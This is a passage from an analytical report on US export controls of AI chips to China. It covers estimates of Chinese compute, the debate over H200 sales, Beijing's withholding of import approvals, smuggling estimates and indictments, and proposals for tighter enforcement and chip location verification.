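The same researcher had forecast that China would add about 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would make up about 60 percent of this and Huawei's chips about 25 percent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories had made illegally for Chinese intermediaries. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, and an H200 is worth about one, so the forecast implied roughly 480,000 H200s. About one-twelfth of them had arrived by mid-November.

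If the rest of the forecast came true, China would end the year with about 144,000 new B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of the range. Smuggling may have made up part of the shortfall. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind that figure.

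Much of the shortfall seems to have come from the Chinese side. In August, *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, described H200 deliveries as highly uncertain despite reports that China might ease its own restrictions on importing them. The firm said the Chinese government was encouraging companies to adopt domestic chips, and expected those chips to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026.

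China depends on American chips more than that figure suggests. A market share covers one year's sales, while the chips already in data centers include several years of American imports. Rented chips don't count as sales in China, and market surveys can easily miss smuggled ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* counted chips shipped, which gives a slow chip the same weight as a fast one. Chinese makers could also win most of the market because it had shrunk. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

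### What satellite images show at Horinger

Most of these numbers come from sales records and guesses, so satellite photographs of data centers are a useful check. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China and runs on Huawei's own chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's computing power from such photographs.

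AI servers produce a lot of heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof shows how much power the chips inside can use. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. They excluded one part of the campus that had too few units for AI work, and estimated that four other buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. They then looked for signs of activity, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or colored blurs where fans were turning, and found that three of the four buildings were running.

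The photographs cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be about 11 percent of all those ever sold, a believable share for one of the country's largest sites.

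The study supports the view that Huawei's chips are being used on a large scale. The biggest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The campus is growing, though slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a directory entry with a construction timeline, shows 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026. It projects 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building designed for Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should open. That was the only new building under construction in August 2026, though others may follow.

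### Training depends on American chips more than inference does

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China already has enough compute to build leading AI, because AI work can run in parallel and a company short of fast chips could use four or ten times as many slow ones. Huang was arguing for a policy that would let Nvidia sell more chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that a single national total hides large differences in what the chips can do.

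Huang's argument works better for inference than for training. One user's request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can spread its customers over many sites and kinds of hardware. During a large training run, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, and a fault in one can hold up the others. Training also needs reliable software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years, although they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

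SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had the training of its next model delayed in 2025 by its use of Huawei chips. In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the generation after that model, and said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. A company can optimize a finished model to run well on Ascends whatever chips it used for training, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on them. A stronger example of training on Chinese chips is the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

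Developers' disclosures are a poor guide to how many Chinese models rely on American hardware. Corvino suspects that Chinese labs understate their training compute because a low number makes them look efficient and less in need of chips. A lab that trained on smuggled chips has an even stronger reason not to disclose what hardware it used.

Training may need only a small part of the total. Corvino started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model on Nvidia H800s, and raised that by half to allow for underreporting. After adding other labs, failed runs and experiments, he estimated 298 million H100-hours a year for all of China. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent of capacity, 128,000 H100-equivalents would be enough, which is less than a third of Zakaria's estimate of smuggled chips.

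Even if Washington stopped most smuggling, the chips that still got through could matter a great deal for training. But smuggled chips are less useful than the same number of legally bought ones, because they may be scattered among many owners and Nvidia will not service them when they fail. Labs would also probably train larger models if they had more good chips, in which case the 128,000 figure reflects supply more than demand.

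Rented chips avoid these problems, and many of those in Southeast Asia are newer than any China can legally import. Zakaria doubted that Chinese labs could use them for large training runs because sending data between countries takes too long. That is probably wrong, because the constant traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data center, and it hardly matters if data takes a fraction of a second longer to reach an engineer in Beijing. A reader of the article also disputed Zakaria's point on these grounds, and suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

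For inference, American chips are easier to replace but still important. In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek served most of its output on Western hardware, even though Chinese chips were available. The H20 has slow arithmetic but fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Counting China's 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100-equivalents therefore understates how much the country depends on them for inference.

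Inference is also where the need for chips is growing fastest. Corvino notes that the world's use of AI output has been rising about fivefold a year. If China's use grew as fast in 2026, it would need about 2.2 million H100-equivalents to serve users, up from 431,000. That is more than Zakaria counts inside the country.

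## Does selling chips to China keep it dependent?

Supporters of chip sales expect China to keep relying on American technology as long as it can buy it. Events since 2025 only partly support this view. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, but their government let in only a small fraction of the H200s that Washington offered in 2026, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

### The case for selling

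Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He was defending sales of the H20, which he called Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip (AI Frontiers, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, 2026). The idea was that Chinese engineers would keep writing software for American hardware while Chinese companies stayed a few steps behind American ones.

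*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institution, focuses more on Huawei. A shortage of American chips gives Huawei more customers in China, so it has more reason to invest and could eventually sell better chips abroad. People in much of the world already use Huawei phones and other devices that can run AI outside a data center. A company in Africa or Latin America may prefer data center chips that work well with those devices. This preference hardly matters while American chips are much better, but it could decide the sale if Huawei's were about as good. The commentary therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones.

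Nvidia, which would earn revenue from the sales, makes a similar case. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, spent months lobbying for permission to sell the H200 to China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

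Supporters add that foreign sales help pay for American research, but Nvidia is not short of money for research. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports a price of about $27,000 for each H200 offered to China, so a million of them would bring in about $27 billion. Nvidia returned more than that to its shareholders, $28.1 billion, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, when it took in $107.6 billion from data centers. The argument is stronger for a smaller chip designer, or for Nvidia if American demand collapsed.

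Selling chips to China also preserves some US influence, because the United States can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips only if China expects to buy them.

### How CUDA holds developers

The hope of keeping China dependent rests largely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. AI developers usually describe a model in a general programming framework rather than write instructions for the chip themselves. The framework then calls ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying grids of numbers or passing data between chips. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades writing these routines and tuning them to its hardware.

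A company that moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to find or write replacements for Nvidia's software. It must check that its model still produces the same results and work out again how to synchronize thousands of chips during a training run. Its engineers can no longer use skills they spent years learning. Nvidia's networking equipment also makes switching harder, because a company that has wired a data center around it cannot simply plug in another maker's processors.

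Most of this expense is paid only once, so it matters less to a large buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that moving a company's software costs $100 million. Spread over 10,000 chips, that adds $10,000 to the cost of each, more than a third of the reported price of an H200. Spread over 500,000 chips, it adds $200. Switching away from CUDA is therefore harder for a university or a start-up than for Alibaba or ByteDance. It is easier still for a whole country, because once Huawei or a big Chinese lab has written a good replacement, everyone else can use it.

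### Why critics expect China to leave anyway

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, accepts that CUDA gives developers a strong reason to stay with Nvidia. But its paper *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) compares selling a chip to selling a generator. A power company can keep setting the price of electricity or cut it off, but the maker of a generator can't control what the buyer powers with it. The buyer can also add other generators later, just as Chinese companies could use American chips today and gradually mix in Chinese ones.

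CNAS points out that American labs have already reduced their reliance on Nvidia. Google's AI division depended on Nvidia's chips for its early breakthroughs but now trains its Gemini models on chips Google designed. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia's chips, then moved most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google. Both companies did this without the political pressure to switch that Chinese labs face.

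These cases show that a strong lab can leave CUDA if it has good chips to move to. They are weaker evidence about China, because both labs moved to other American designs and Huawei's chips are harder to use. A closer parallel is Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up that has released a model trained on domestic chips. Bresnick (2026) gives this example in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an analysis for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

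Bresnick argues that Beijing wants to buy American chips while developing replacements for them. China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and the government is still investing tens of billions of dollars in the industry. They know that Washington could cut off sales at any time, even after a period of easier access. If Bresnick is right, selling more chips helps Chinese AI companies now without slowing the development of replacements. It may also help the Chinese military, whose procurement documents repeatedly mention DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on American hardware.

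The two sides disagree most about whether American sales take business away from Huawei. China does not make enough good chips to meet its own demand, so Huawei can probably sell all it makes even if Nvidia's H200s reach China. American sales could still slow Huawei indirectly. Huawei's software improves as more developers use it and report faults, and developers have less reason to use it if they can get Nvidia's chips. This effect would be largest among the leading labs, whose engineers are the most useful to Huawei.

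### The H20 and its lesson for buyers

In January 2025, while Nvidia was legally selling its H20 chip to China, DeepSeek released a model that persuaded many Americans that China was closer behind than they had thought. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the H20 to China and told Nvidia the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion as a result.

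The policy lasted about three months. In July, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. In August the administration lifted the restrictions in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

By then Beijing had grown wary. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials later discouraged companies from buying it. That autumn the government told new data centers built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Beijing had good reason to avoid relying on American chips, since Washington had just banned the H20 and then allowed its sale again, and the commerce secretary had talked about addiction.

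China had nevertheless acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, and Beijing kept funding a domestic chip industry while they were coming in. This counts against the idea that sales would persuade China to give up on its own chips. But it doesn't show how much faster Huawei would have grown if Nvidia had sold none, which was Brookings's concern.

### What the January 2026 rule allowed

The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for selling it to China.

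To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is well within these limits. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips are too fast. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia could not use this route for a new chip designed for China.

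For each product, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that its sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no faster than the license allows. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to enter the United States before going to China, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff when they do.

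IFP estimated that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. If China received a million, its AI labs would gain about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could produce in 2026. AI Frontiers put the limit at two million. Even the lower figure would have been enough to test whether large sales change China's behavior.

IFP also examined how such sales would affect the United States. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and few American customers were buying the chip new. Exporting those might have had little effect on American companies, although some might have wanted them at the Chinese price. Making more H200s would take capacity from other chips, because the factories that supply processors and memory were already full. The H200 uses the same kind of memory stack as Nvidia's faster B200. If memory makers could not produce any more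 of it, every 100,000 H200s made for China would delay about 75,000 B200s, and the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s for China in early 2026. By IFP's ratio, these could have delayed nearly 190,000 B200s.

### Beijing holds back the H200

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. In March Nvidia stopped making them while it waited for Chinese approval, and later that month Huang said it had the approvals and would restart production. But in June, Bresnick wrote that Beijing had still not approved imports. By then Chinese officials had told data center operators to get more than half of their chips from domestic producers. According to reports Bresnick cites, officials had also told AI labs to use Chinese chips for inference and were considering allowing H200s for advanced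 research.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington had licensed ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, to buy up to about 100,000 chips each, so their combined allowance may have been close to a million. But Beijing required most of these chips to stay outside the mainland, and the companies could not easily send them to their data centers in other countries because the American rule kept a presumption of denial for such exports.

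In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number of the chips held up in Hong Kong at about 600,000. The table compares this with how many H200s Chinese companies had ordered and how many had reached the mainland.

| Measure | H200s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million | IFP |
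| Exports possible under the US cap | 787,000 to 1 million | IFP |
| Nvidia's total stock by March, if it had sold none | About 950,000 | IFP |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| On the mainland by mid-November | About 40,000 | Grunewald |

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and Washington had issued its rule on remote access the day before the announcement. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said the board recognized that national security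 was changing the company's market. Nvidia may therefore have had its own reasons to stop, but Beijing had been turning away most of the chips for months.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter to October 25, about 2 percent of its data center revenue. At $27,000 a chip, that would be roughly 89,000 H200s, twice as many as Grunewald thinks had entered the mainland. Chips that buyers own but keep in Hong Kong could explain the difference. According to the same Reuters report, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, which fits Grunewald's lower estimate.

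Nvidia's share of legal sales in China is now close to zero. The company assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. TrendForce forecast in August that all foreign suppliers together would have a little over 10 percent of the high-end market in 2026. Nvidia's share of the chips already running in China remains far larger.

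Beijing has said little about its reasons. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026) that when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Nvidia's announcement, he said China had already explained its position on American chips many times. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

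### Companies stayed locked in, but their government did not

Chinese companies ordered the H200 in large numbers while their government was discouraging them from buying American chips. They still wanted Nvidia's chips in the autumn. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI*, 2026). The total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never be carried out, so spending on Nvidia's chips would be well below $3.2 billion. Still, the documents show that even some public bodies continue to prefer them.

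In October a Chinese university's procurement notice listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $61,000, more than twice the reported export price. The price for such a small order may include taxes and a dealer's margin, so it is weak evidence of what large companies would pay.

Lock-in is strongest in training. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for sale to China. Beijing's instructions are consistent with this, since they steer inference toward Chinese chips and treat the H200 as a research chip.

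CUDA therefore appears to tie the companies that write the software to Nvidia's chips, much as Nvidia hopes. This did not stop the Chinese government from restricting imports, since it controls the border and does not have to rewrite the code. Lutnick's plan depended on the companies' preference prevailing over the government's, which did not happen in 2026. Washington gained little leverage from its offer because Beijing had shown that it could leave most of the chips in a warehouse.

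The episode is a poor test of what sales would have achieved if Washington had never restricted them. Beijing received the offer after more than three years of tightening controls and only months after the H20 ban. Supporters of sales can reasonably say that the restrictions had already led China to distrust American suppliers. Bresnick counters that China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. The history supports this for the government, but few companies had a reason to try Huawei's AI chips until the controls restricted their access to better ones from Nvidia.

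Beijing could also refuse the H200s without losing access to American computing power. China's leading labs were using newer Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, and smugglers were bringing others into the country. If Washington closes off those sources, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong will become more valuable to China, and Beijing may change its mind. Beijing may also have refused in the hope of getting a better chip, since Washington had been considering a slightly weaker version of Blackwell for China. Because China had other sources of American computing power, Beijing's willingness to go without H200s for several months does not show that China can do without American chips.

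### Pegging exports to China's own chips

AI Frontiers proposes a compromise between selling freely and refusing to sell. The United States would let companies export a limited number of chips about as good as the best that China makes in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for Chinese customers, but China would not get better chips each time Nvidia improved its own. The Trump administration was reportedly planning instead to allow sales of chips about 18 months behind the best American ones. Under that policy, the chips China imports would improve at Nvidia's pace, even if Huawei made no progress.

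The H200 would fail this test because it has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. A strict peg to the 910C would allow a TPP of about 12,000, still five times that of the H20. Nvidia would probably have to make a slower version of an existing chip, and BIS would have to change its rule to allow a chip that was not on sale in the United States in January 2026. Only chips that China produces in large numbers would count, so a Chinese company could not raise the limit by unveiling a prototype.

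The limit on quantity would depend on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which AI Frontiers estimates is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. It suggests a target of 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow significant sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would stop exports whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1 and allow them to resume when it rose again.

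Either rule requires a reliable count of China's chips, and the estimates in the previous section vary greatly depending on which chips are included. If American companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, they have 10.2 times the computing power of the chips that China has made or legally imported. Including smuggled chips lowers the ratio to 7.7 to 1, and adding rented capacity lowers it to about 4.9 to 1, though American companies own some of the rented chips. Moolenaar's rule would allow sales under the narrowest count and forbid them under the other two.

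Even China's own chip production is disputed. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Moolenaar has suggested that the intelligence agencies produce an estimate once a year, but an error would affect a year of sales, and the chips would stay in use long after it was corrected. AI Frontiers accepts that some error is unavoidable and says officials should decide whether they worry more about overestimating or underestimating China. If they worry more about underestimating it, they should choose a ratio that allows fewer sales.

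The compromise would also need Beijing's consent. China turned away most of the H200s it could have bought, although they were faster than anything Huawei made. It would have even less reason to let in American chips that were no better than its own.

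## Can Chinese companies be kept from acquiring American chips?

Washington's ban on Chinese ownership of advanced American chips has made them scarcer and more expensive in China, but it has not kept them out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. The real amount could be less than half or more than double that estimate, because undetected shipments can't be counted.

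### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI's first model covers diversion, the movement of controlled chips from a lawful buyer or destination to a prohibited one. Epoch AI used indictments and investigative journalism to list twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had allegedly gone to China or were missing. The cases involved about 157,000 chips in total, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s.

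The true total could be lower, since courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It is probably higher, because the list leaves out every scheme that nobody has discovered. The model corrects for both problems:

chips smuggled = (alleged chips that really arrived) ÷ (share of smuggling detected)

Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its central guess is that investigators detect about 25 percent of smuggling, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived. If investigators detect only 10 percent, the same 130,000 implies a total of 1.3 million, and if they detect 80 percent, about 160,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible, though it gives the upper end as 60 percent in one footnote.

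Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its guess partly on tax evasion, where about 25 percent of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33 percent do. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier sales.

The second model is based on dealers inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and dealers can look for customers openly. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000. It then raised the result to include buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that dealers handle about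 82 percent of the trade. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two models, with more weight on the diversion model, produced the combined median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than that of either model, which is justified only if the models' errors tend to differ. The models share some evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

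Epoch AI compares its results with estimates from CNAS, for 2024, and from ChinaTalk, which extended the CNAS figure through 2025:

| Period and measure | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2024 and 2025, chips | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
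| 2024 and 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimates 23 percent more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk does, but 47 percent more computing power. It estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI's resale model takes many of its ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

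Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so for a Chinese company that can find a dealer, the ban works much like a tax of 50 to 100 percent. It matters less to a wealthy AI lab that needs several thousand chips than to a cloud company that needs several hundred thousand.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send American-assembled servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the server maker Supermicro. The indictment does not name the company, but Supermicro acknowledged its links to all three men, according to Rubenfeld's *Deception,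 ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (2026). Supermicro said the men had acted against its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators.

Prosecutors allege that the men sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to buyers in China, and that they deceived Supermicro's compliance staff and government inspectors. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

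On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used several companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. A broker charged in March pleaded guilty in October. Shao and the third man charged in March are fugitives.

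Megaspeed was already under suspicion because of a gap in its inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They may be in storage or in another country, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

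Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Inquisitr's later *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes a more cautious position. It reports that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, but that Huang promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

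Epoch AI's estimates may count some chips twice. Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because they seemed to involve different suppliers, but prosecutors allege in the December indictment that some of the Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed or its customers.

Smaller cases suggest that the trade does not depend on one or two large networks. Later in March, prosecutors charged three other people over servers that also appear to be Supermicro's. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* says prosecutors did not accuse the company of wrongdoing. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. According to The Wire China, many of the smuggled chips were H200s, and the announcement came on the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

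C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smuggling in public records instead of court cases. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. In trade data, it also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

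C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, so its totals are certain to be low. They come to about $15 million, less than 1 percent of the value in the Supermicro case. The study adds little to the estimates of volume, but it shows that restricted chips were in official Chinese purchasing records years after the ban began. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

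### The gap for overseas subsidiaries

Some Chinese companies may have acquired chips abroad without smuggling. The Trump administration gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which left exporters unsure whether the November 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. A Chinese AI company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license.

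The uncertainty lasted about a year. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a spokesperson presented the guidance as a clarification, but that it came after an anonymous paper had circulated in Washington warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened." Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter.

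A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone through this gap. If this single anonymous estimate is right, Chinese companies got about as many chips from a year of legal confusion as from two years of smuggling. Most of the chips obtained through the gap would be missing from the smuggling estimates, which cover only chips that physically entered China.

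The guidance applies to future sales. It does not require data centers to turn off chips they already have, and it lets companies keep servicing them, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia’s top chips reach Chinese*. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, pointed to another gap. Chip factories such as TSMC no longer had to run extra checks to confirm that the advanced chips they made were not for Chinese shell companies. A Chinese company could use this gap to have chips it designed made abroad, whereas the subsidiary gap concerned finished chips from Nvidia and AMD.

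### What tighter enforcement would take

BIS would need more people to investigate suspicious sales and visit buyers. In the Supermicro case, Supermicro paused sales to Megaspeed in about February 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to it in June, and prosecutors filed the first charges in March 2026. Chips that went to China in the meantime could already have spent a year training Chinese models. Investigators cannot easily recover those chips, so faster investigations would help more than heavier sentences.

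Inspecting data centers would take relatively few people. One review identified 775 data centers outside the United States. If a team could inspect two a week, eight teams could visit all of them in a year. Even several times as many teams would cost little compared with the value of the chips in a single large case. BIS would also need analysts who can trace ownership and trade records, because a company that passes servers on to China may not have a data center to inspect.

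Sellers already check their buyers, but they don't always act on the same information. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed about four months after Supermicro put it on hold. Prosecutors allege that Liaw kept helping to procure servers for Megaspeed during the hold, so even a seller with good rules can fail if a senior insider ignores them. BIS could reduce both problems by requiring sellers to report rejected customers and sharing the names with the industry.

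A check at the time of sale is also weak evidence of where a chip will be six months later. Epoch AI mentions a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff, yet the chips from that order still appear on the list of diversions. C4ADS therefore recommends checking buyers after the sale and treating compliance as a continuing duty. For this to work, BIS would need a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to update it when they resold or moved a chip.

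With such a register, inspectors could catch large diversions by checking a small random sample. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, use the relevant formula for testing security chips at the factory. If inspectors check a share *p* of all registered chips and *n* chips are missing, their chance of choosing at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors check a random 1 percent of chips and 500 are missing, the chance that they discover at least one missing chip is over 99 percent. If only 20 are missing, the chance is about 18 percent. Random checks could make it very risky to divert thousands of chips, but a small dealer might escape notice for years. The method works only if inspectors choose which chips to check and can confirm that each one is genuine.

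Most of these checks would have to take place in countries where the United States has no police powers. C4ADS found routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and in November 2025 federal authorities arrested four men who had allegedly sent chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fortune (2025). To search a warehouse or a data center in these countries, American officials need permission from the host government, which may not want to spend money enforcing an American rule against customers who bring in business.

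Washington can offer other countries easier access to chips if they cooperate, or require licenses if they don't. In November 2026, it began requiring licenses for most shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Thailand but not Vietnam or India.

### Chips that can report their location

A chip that could prove where it was would save inspectors many of these visits. The most ambitious proposal uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

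maximum distance = 100 kilometers × (round-trip time in milliseconds)

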